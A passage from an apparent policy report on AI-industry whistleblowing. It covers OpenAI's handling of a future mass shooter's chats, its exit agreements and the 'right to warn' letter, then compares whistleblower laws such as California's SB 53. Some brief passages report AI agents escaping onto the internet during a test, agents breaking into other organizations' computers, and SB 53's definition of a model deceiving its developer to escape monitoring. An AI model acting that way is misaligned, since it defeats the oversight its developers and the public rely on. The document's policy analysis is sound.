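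She can do more inside the company, such as asking for a full investigation or an outside expert's opinion, writing down why she thinks the user is dangerous, or asking someone to check again in a month. But a ban makes that later check much harder, because the user stops using the company's chatbot, or seems to. A Canadian law enforcement source told *Mother Jones* that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk, and that it left the person free to use another chatbot.

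If a reviewer believed that someone would die within hours and her managers refused to act, many people would think she should call the police anyway and accept the consequences. The June 2025 case was harder because the attack was eight months away. The employees who wanted to report the user could have been right that she was dangerous without being able to say when, or whether, she would attack.

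### The case for reporting more

The strongest reason for a low threshold is that usually only the user and the AI company can read a chatbot conversation. On social media, a classmate who notices a threat can report it. Even the company may not look at messages on business accounts. OpenAI sells these accounts to more than a million businesses, and one industry source told Mother Jones that they are often "a total blind spot."

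The police may also have information that would make the messages more alarming. Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalization, and in 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. They later seized guns from the home, then returned them. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know this history when they read her messages, and the police, who did, hadn't seen the messages.

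Authorities said at first that the returned guns were not the ones she used, but according to news coverage in November 2026, a court filing alleges that one of them was. If so, a report from OpenAI might have given the police a reason to oppose returning it. But nobody may have acted on the report, just as nobody acted on the other warnings on file.

A company that alerts the police only when a threat is imminent can be too late. About three minutes before the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University began, the suspect asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun, according to a local television station's analysis of the chat logs. No human reviewer could have read that message and reached the police in time.

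In October 2026, American prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the Tumbler Ridge attack. They allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations in private messages from November 2025 onward. OpenAI's leaders may therefore have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025. But the timing also makes imminence look like a poor test, because by November the company had banned the account its staff were worried about and had not noticed the new one.

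### The case for reporting less

People who write about violence may be working on a novel, playing a game, studying a past massacre or venting about a boss. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told *Mother Jones* that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms," and that police have mishandled many of the reports they received. OpenAI has given a similar reason for its threshold, saying that needless police involvement can distress users and their families.

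A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone who is suicidal or confused. Frequent reports to police could also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some it might have persuaded to get help. And the AI company has to judge each person from text alone, without a teacher or relative who could explain that the user is writing a horror story.

Therapists face a version of this problem. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient, and the victim in Tarasoff was a particular woman. OpenAI's reviewers had never met Van Rootselaar, and it is not publicly known whether she had named a target by June.

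### How many innocent users a good filter would report

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, according to *Mother Jones*. The other numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose one in a million of a service's 800 million users, or 800 people, is planning a serious attack. An automated filter catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. Human reviewers then read every flagged account, dismiss 99 percent of the innocent users, and report 90 percent of the flagged planners to the police.

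| Illustrative numbers | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | 799,999,200 |
| Flagged by the filter | 720 | about 800,000 |
| Reported to the police | 648 | about 8,000 |

The filter flags about 1,100 innocent people for every user planning an attack. Careful human review reduces this to about 12, which some people might accept to prevent a massacre. But if only 80 users were planning attacks, the police would receive about 65 correct reports and still about 8,000 wrong ones.

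If the company lowers its threshold, so that reviewers refer 95 percent of the planners to the police but dismiss only 95 percent of the innocent users, the police receive reports on 36 more planners and about 32,000 more innocent people, or nearly 900 for each extra planner. Finding the last few planners means reporting many more innocent people because those planners' messages look most like everyone else's.

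Whether 32,000 extra false alarms are too many depends partly on what happens after a report. *Mother Jones* describes threat assessment teams, in which people with mental health and police training gather information from several sources before deciding whether to intervene. If such a team makes a few discreet inquiries, a false alarm may do little harm. If the police send armed officers to the person's door, that many false alarms would be very hard to defend.

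The arithmetic is a good argument against sending every automated flag to the police, but it is much less relevant to the June 2025 decision. By then employees had read several days of messages, and some thought the danger was real. The leaders needed to know how often users turn out to be dangerous when trained staff disagree about them. To estimate this from past cases, OpenAI would have to learn what later happened to the people it had not reported, and it would usually have no way to find out.

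### What OpenAI, governments and courts have done since

OpenAI contacted the RCMP two days after the attack. Canadian ministers met its executives on February 24, and on February 26 O'Leary promised them a direct contact for the police and better detection of banned users who return. She also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for reporting accounts more flexible, because a user may not mention the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. She added that the company would report the account it had banned in June under the new criteria.

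This concession suggests that the employees who wanted to call the police had judged the account much as OpenAI would now, and that the old criteria were the main obstacle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

The Canadian government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes and reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to headlines in The Logic. In September, after *Mother Jones* published its account of the chats, the government said the account raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

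The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker gravely wounded, filed the first lawsuit in British Columbia on March 9, IBTimes UK reported. Seven families sued in California in April, and 30 more people who had been at the school followed on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, the province sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

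On September 18 OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases. It argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and where the courts know the local law on policing, guns and mental health (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument is fair for questions about how the police and health services treated Van Rootselaar, but weaker for the question of who at OpenAI overruled whom, because the company's headquarters are in California. As of early December 2026, public reports showed no court decision on whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone.

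Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the law should require companies to report violent threats. He told NPR that only the people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. A legal duty would give a worried reviewer a rule to cite when her managers hesitate. But it could also lead companies to report every doubtful case to protect themselves, sending the police many of the false alarms that human reviewers now remove. Legislators could reduce that risk by sending reports first to a threat assessment team and protecting companies that decide in good faith, and for recorded reasons, not to report.

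## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" proposal

The OpenAI employees who wanted to alert Canadian police in 2025 needed their managers' permission to share what they had read. Before May 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it.

A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticize a company. It can forbid much more than a confidentiality agreement, which protects only secrets. A former researcher who told a newspaper that OpenAI released its products too quickly could break the promise without revealing a secret.

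### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. Equity *vests* once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and she normally keeps it when she leaves. But according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had threatened since at least 2017 to take back vested equity, often worth millions of dollars, or make it impossible to sell if people refused to sign its exit papers.

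Anyone who signed the exit agreement gave up criticizing OpenAI for life and became personally liable, without limit, for any later harm to its finances or reputation. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a violation. New recruits were therefore unlikely to hear from former staff what terms they would face when they left.

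In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, which left departing employees little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk losing their vested equity. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual."

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years. He announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its rush to build more powerful models. On May 11 he confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, and that the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn &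 Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that helps AI staff report problems.

Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He had risked most of his family's money to keep the right to state an opinion, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing what he had seen.

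Piper's first article appeared on May 17. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologized for the threat and said he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Gizmodo. Four days later, Vox published leaked documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave OpenAI wide power to take equity back. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the terms, since executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, but he was responsible for them either way.

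OpenAI then told current and former employees in a memo that it had never canceled vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from their earlier promises not to criticize the company, except where it had made the same promise to them. It did not release anyone from confidentiality.

More than 500 people may have signed the old agreements, but AIWI counted only five who had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Many of the others may have had nothing they wanted to say. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the company had not answered whether it would let its critics sell their equity. Equity that its holders can't sell is not worth much to them, so OpenAI could have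 honored the memo and still kept most of the threat.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop anyone from going to a regulator.

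The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement can break the rule even if it never silences anybody. In 2015 the engineering contractor KBR paid $130,000 to settle a case about the wording of a form, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting a violation.

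The rule protects reports about securities violations, so it would do little for most people who are worried about AI. It could help an engineer who believed her company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not one who thought that a plan was dangerous and that the company had described it honestly.

That month, five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint and asked him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalize staff for raising concerns. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

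### The letter's four demands

On June 4, 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind, one of whom had left, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their proposal is often called the *right to warn*, meaning that staff of AI companies could report serious risks without retaliation even where nobody has broken a law. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter called on AI companies to make four commitments:

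1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns. Nor will it retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit."
2. The company will facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise.
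3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism." It will let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an organization, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property remain appropriately protected.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed." Employees should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily, and should first use the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public.

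### Risks that break no law

The signers argued that AI companies know much that outsiders do not about the dangers of their systems, and have only weak duties to tell governments about it. That leaves current and former employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity," they wrote, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

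This argument is mostly right. In 2024, an American company that cut short a new model's safety tests would not usually have broken any law. Caroline Hunter faced the same difficulty at Polaroid, because selling film to South Africa was legal. An engineer with a security clearance would face it today if the Pentagon used a model for intrusive but lawful surveillance.

Existing law is a little broader than the signers suggested. Some of it covers specific dangers to public health or safety as well as crimes, and financial rules can protect people whose concerns fall under them. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that public health rules might cover certain catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover AI systems that are too good at persuasion. Lawmakers have since passed or proposed statutes written for AI companies.

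Employees can warn about something legal without overruling their managers, because a warning doesn't stop the company from doing anything. There is a good argument against giving engineers a veto over legal activities, since changing the law is up to voters and legislators. But legislators need warnings, because they can hardly regulate a danger they have never heard of.

### Who decides what counts as a serious risk?

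The letter does not define a "risk-related concern." Saunders, who signed it, defines one as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. This definition covers both a model that might help build a biological weapon and a chatbot that gives bad recipes. It also includes downstream harms, such as a ministry's misuse of a model to sort asylum claims.

Saunders replies that the demands are principles rather than laws, and that companies would have to work out the details. He would leave much of the judgment to the people who receive the reports. In his example of a good system, an anonymous report goes simultaneously to every board member, a relevant regulator and a government body with technical expertise. An employee can then report a risk without first proving that it is serious, and no single executive can suppress the report.

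Whether "other processes have failed" is harder to judge. Saunders imagines a company that promises to answer within 30 days and then doesn't, after which the employee talks to a reporter. But a company could also answer on time, explain its reasoning and do nothing. OpenAI's leaders heard their staff's concerns about the Tumbler Ridge attacker and rejected them. Those employees might have said the process had failed, while their managers would have said it had worked and the employees had lost the argument. An outside body could settle such disputes, but the letter doesn't give it that power.

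### Can companies still keep their secrets?

A company that lets staff speak freely about risks might lose secrets to competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on these grounds, according to The Information.

Saunders answers by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. He counts something as a trade secret if a competitor could use it to copy the system. Companies often treat everything else that isn't public as confidential too, including embarrassing conversations. If managers said openly at work that they didn't care whether their software made fair decisions, an employee could repeat this without helping anyone build a rival product.

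The distinction works well for that example and less well for technical evidence. To explain why a model is dangerous, a researcher might have to describe how the company trained it. The letter proposes sending such details to the board, a regulator or an independent body that has to keep them confidential, but it would also protect someone who published them as a last resort.

Some information is also dangerous even if it has no commercial value. The weaknesses that AI companies found in widely used cryptography in 2026 would be useful to criminals, and a frightened employee could do more harm by publishing them than by staying silent. The letter's rule against releasing confidential information "unnecessarily" would count against publishing them, but the employee would have to judge what is necessary.

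The letter does not address another difficulty, the disclosure of customers' secrets. OpenAI can promise not to punish an employee who reveals its own information, but it can't promise that a bank will not sue over the bank's data or that prosecutors will overlook the disclosure of classified information. The four demands would therefore do less for an employee worried about a customer's conduct than for one worried about a model.

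### Would partly informed staff raise false alarms?

Employees who raise concerns would probably get some things wrong, because few of them see a whole project. Someone who knows that a safety test ended early may not know that another team repeated it. The "right to warn" letter did not describe any specific incidents. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* drew attention to this omission in its title. The signers had a fair excuse, since they were still bound by the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about, but readers had to take a lot on trust.

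Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the signers for free, compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. Schools accept false alarms because a missed fire is much worse. But a claim about an unreleased model is harder to check than a fire alarm, because an outside expert can't examine the model unless the company gives her access.

The best remedy is to give the people who receive warnings the means to check them. Partial knowledge is useful to someone who can find the rest. An investigator with Crypto AG's ownership records, for example, could have explained the weakness that Mengia Caflisch found. The letter asks companies to let staff contact an independent organization, but it doesn't ask them to let that organization inspect anything. Saunders suggests the organization could at least announce that it had received several confidential concerns about a company,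 without giving details. This would warn the public, but the company would have few specifics to respond to.

A right to warn could also borrow the reasonable-belief standard from existing whistleblower laws. Most employees are fairly cautious anyway. In the Transformer article, a journalist who covered Edward Snowden's leaks writes that almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with tried an official channel before going to the press.

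### What companies have done since the letter

OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clause when the letter appeared. Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce existing ones. AIWI reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 in January 2026 for stating that such agreements cannot prevent reports about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0, because they had disclosed no such protection.

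The demand for an anonymous process has had a weaker response. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that when the letter came out, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee of board members and safety leaders. The hotline had been running since April 2024. In October 2024, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, which bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. It expanded the policy in January 2026.

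Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. AIWI found that the ban on retaliation might be voluntary rather than binding, and that it was unclear how separate the process was from lawyers and executives. Neither account describes the kind of independent organization the letter asked for. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in a company that restricts projects to small groups, because if only six people know about a problem, their manager can make a good guess at who reported it.

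AIWI has run a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which Kokotajlo supports. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, also wants companies to publish how many internal reports they receive and what happens to them. An employee would learn more from those numbers than from a promise. According to AIWI, OpenAI was still the only major AI company that had published its full policy by January 2026. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish the rest. Meta and Alphabet did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. One company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

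A "culture of open criticism" is difficult to measure from outside. In July 2026, employees of AI companies began signing a public statement about the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as of July 28, when it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Fewer than a quarter of the signers were anonymous, compared with four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 letter. The smaller anonymous share looks like progress, but agreeing with a senior executive takes less courage than contradicting one, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was near the top of the list.

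Other evidence is less encouraging. Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book criticizing the company. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. AIWI's review of company responses to the letter mentions no company that has promised to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information as a last resort.

Three of the 2024 signers still work in the industry. Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign by name, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic. But companies compete to hire researchers this accomplished, and they might be less forgiving of an ordinary engineer who signed.

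### Leaving in order to speak

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning on September 8, 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post on X, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). He accused both of "gambling with our lives." According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake.

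Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He gave up equity he had not yet earned, as anyone who leaves early does, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take equity Kokotajlo already owned. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do later because of the competition.

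Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency." Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, reported that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk agreed within days that AI development needed to slow down. The post wasn't the only cause of this reaction, because AI agents had also recently broken into other organizations' computers, which gave people a more concrete reason to worry.

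On October 5 he testified voluntarily before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. He said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. He also shared inside knowledge that was easier to verify than this prediction, namely that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Stan (2026) reported in *More likely than not that humanity loses control* that policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk when the council questioned them.

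Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because it legally requires the witness to answer. Turner's testimony dealt directly with a downstream use, Google's Pentagon contract. He said he had tried to stop the contract by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Yonatan Zunger had a similar experience with his privacy report on Dragonfly. Turner could at least tell the public what had happened, which Joseph Rotblat could not do when he left Los Alamos.

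Three days after the hearing, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who had endorsed the 2024 letter, asked safety-minded researchers to quit. Bengio (2026) argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their employers' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He also has a stake in this, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he wants such people to join it or similar groups.

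The main argument against leaving is that employees have, as Bengio conceded, "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Google staff needed access to the company's code to check whether Dragonfly had really ended. If every worried reviewer had left OpenAI before June 2025, perhaps nobody would have argued for calling the Canadian police. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI had taken days to discover that its AI agents had escaped onto the internet during an internal test, but he had left two years earlier and must have learned this from someone else.

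In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) described former colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building but feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Benton joined METR, an outside evaluator. He worried that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing." An outside evaluator sees less than an employee but can publish findings that an employee might have to keep confidential.

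Staying at an AI company helps the public only if employees act on what they know. Coxon described an atmosphere "of almost resignation," in which colleagues focused on making their own work as safe as they could. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, has instead said publicly that he thinks the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10 percent, and has kept his job. An engineer who knows something about a particular customer is in a harder position, because she would have to reveal confidential facts rather than a personal estimate. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Speaking confidentially would let the engineer keep her job and her access, as long as the company could not identify her.

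## What whistleblower laws cover at AI companies

An employee may be unable to enforce her company's promise not to punish critics. A whistleblower law gives her a claim she can take to a court or a government agency, but no single American law covers everyone who works on AI. Her protection can depend on which state her office is in and whether what worries her is illegal.

The table compares the main laws and one federal bill as of December 2026. Reports of classified information follow separate rules.

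| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Grounds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 (in force) | Employees in any industry | A breach of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause to believe it | A lawsuit for damages; penalties up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause to believe it | A lawsuit, court orders, legal costs |
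| New York Labor Law 740 (in force) | Employees and contractors, current and former | An employer's breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act (in force; AI changes from 2027) | Employees | An employer's breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Managers, government agencies, courts | Good-faith belief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
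| EU Whistleblower Directive (covers the AI Act since August 2026) | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants; also relatives and colleagues at risk | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including AI and data protection | The company, public authorities, and in limited cases the public | Reasonable grounds to believe it | Varies by country; the employer must justify its action |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill, not law) | Employees and contractors, current and former | A breach of federal law connected with AI; a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let advanced AI be stolen | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

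None of the American rules covers a disclosure to a journalist.

### California's general law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so section 1102.5 is the law their employees are most likely to need. It applies to every industry. Its text does not require the lawbreaker to be the employer, and in *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), a state appeals court held that it also protects reports about third parties. This matters for downstream harms because the lawbreaker is often a customer.

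*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies two large gaps. The protections cover employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behavior. They also cover only breaches of law, a limit the signers of the "right to warn" letter objected to.

The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for a violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat.

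Section 1102.5 also protects someone who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. But that clause has no reasonable-belief language, so an engineer who refuses a task and is wrong about the law may have less protection than one who does the task and reports it.

### Which employees SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added rules for AI companies. They apply to a "frontier developer," meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

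A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or property loss, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

It is unclear how many people this includes, and courts may have to decide. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff, while a narrow one could cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

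On either reading, the definition is more likely to cover people who know what a model can do than people who know who is using it. An account manager who has read a customer's contract, or an engineer who adapts the model for the customer, may have no responsibility for safety incidents.

SB 53 also helps employees outside the definition, because section 1102.5 lets them report a breach of any law and SB 53 creates new legal duties for companies. An ordinary engineer can now tell the attorney general that her company made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or ignored its own published framework.

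### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee can also report a danger that breaks no law, but it has to be enormous. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

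- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Few of the downstream harms that have troubled technology workers would qualify. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people without using a weapon of mass destruction. Intelligence officers who search recorded phone calls for someone to arrest are directing the software themselves. A flawed system for screening asylum claims could ruin thousands of lives, but through many separate decisions. LawAI notes that even hundreds of deaths might not count if a model caused them in separate incidents.

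SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and from "lawful activity of the federal government." An employee who fears a lawful military use of her company's model therefore can't rely on the catastrophic risk rules, even if the use could kill many people. The exclusion does not cover unlawful use, but the danger must still pass the other tests.

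Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy term in a Pentagon contract might therefore override an employee's right to tell the state attorney general about the project, although the employee could argue that the conflict is not strict.

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to anonymously report catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 inside the company. Employees need only believe in good faith that there is such a risk or breach. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

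SB 53 makes it harder for a manager who holds back a report, as Leslie Groves did with Leo Szilard's petition, to keep the directors from hearing about it. But the law does not require the directors to act on the report, or specify who should run the reporting channel. LawAI worries that a company could have its own lawyers run it, and notes that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person who reported.

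If the company fires a covered employee, she has to show that her protected report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to keep her on while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

A covered employee can also report to the attorney general or a "federal authority." The law does not define "federal authority," and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, with identifying details removed. The first summary should give the first public evidence of whether anyone is using the new rights.

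### What California's lawmakers cut

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that critics complained late amendments had narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards. Readers can check this against two analyses of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025). The first, written for a July hearing, describes the earlier draft, and the second, from September, lists the changes that followed.

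| | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report | All employees, plus outside firms that assess catastrophic risks and those firms' staff | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm happens | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
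| Lawful federal activity | Included | Excluded |

The critics are right that fewer people qualify for protection under the final law. The draft would have protected the account manager and the outside tester, but the final law protects neither when they report a danger that breaks no law. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" may matter as much, because those words could have covered a harm that builds up over months. The lower casualty threshold broadens the law, but only for people who still qualify.

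Every employee can still report a breach of the new transparency rules, so "illusion" is too strong. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee unprecedented and says the law lacks a proper set of remedies. The second criticism is weaker, because SB 53 provides for court orders, recovery of legal costs and a heavy burden of proof on employers.

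There is a reasonable case for narrow coverage. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that whistleblower laws normally concern illegal acts, which makes it clear to everyone what is covered. Researchers who experiment with new technology often disagree about what is dangerous, so a law that protects reports of danger could leave employers and employees unsure which reports it protects. LawAI adds that people whose job is to assess risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

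The business groups also said that existing law was enough, but they were wrong to cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety. Its protections for corporate whistleblowers cover reports of fraud and breaches of securities rules. Their argument for a clear line is better, but it does not favor the definition California chose. Under that definition, an employee may not know whether she qualifies until a court rules, because it is hard to tell whether a danger could kill 50 people and whether she is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" risk.

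### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, without any whistleblower protections of its own. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version the governor signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers, but amendments in March 2026 removed those protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports the removal but attributes it to an earlier amendment.

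New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and dangers that break no law, so the loss is smaller than it looks. The law doesn't require 50 victims, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. A researcher in Manhattan who doesn't work on safety may therefore be freer to report a lawful danger than someone with the same job in San Francisco.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a law firm's summary, says the act also creates confidential reporting channels, requires companies to notify employees of their rights, and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act. That general law has covered substantial and specific dangers to the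 public since 2025, so an Illinois employee who isn't a covered employee under the AI act may still be protected.

### The European Union's rules

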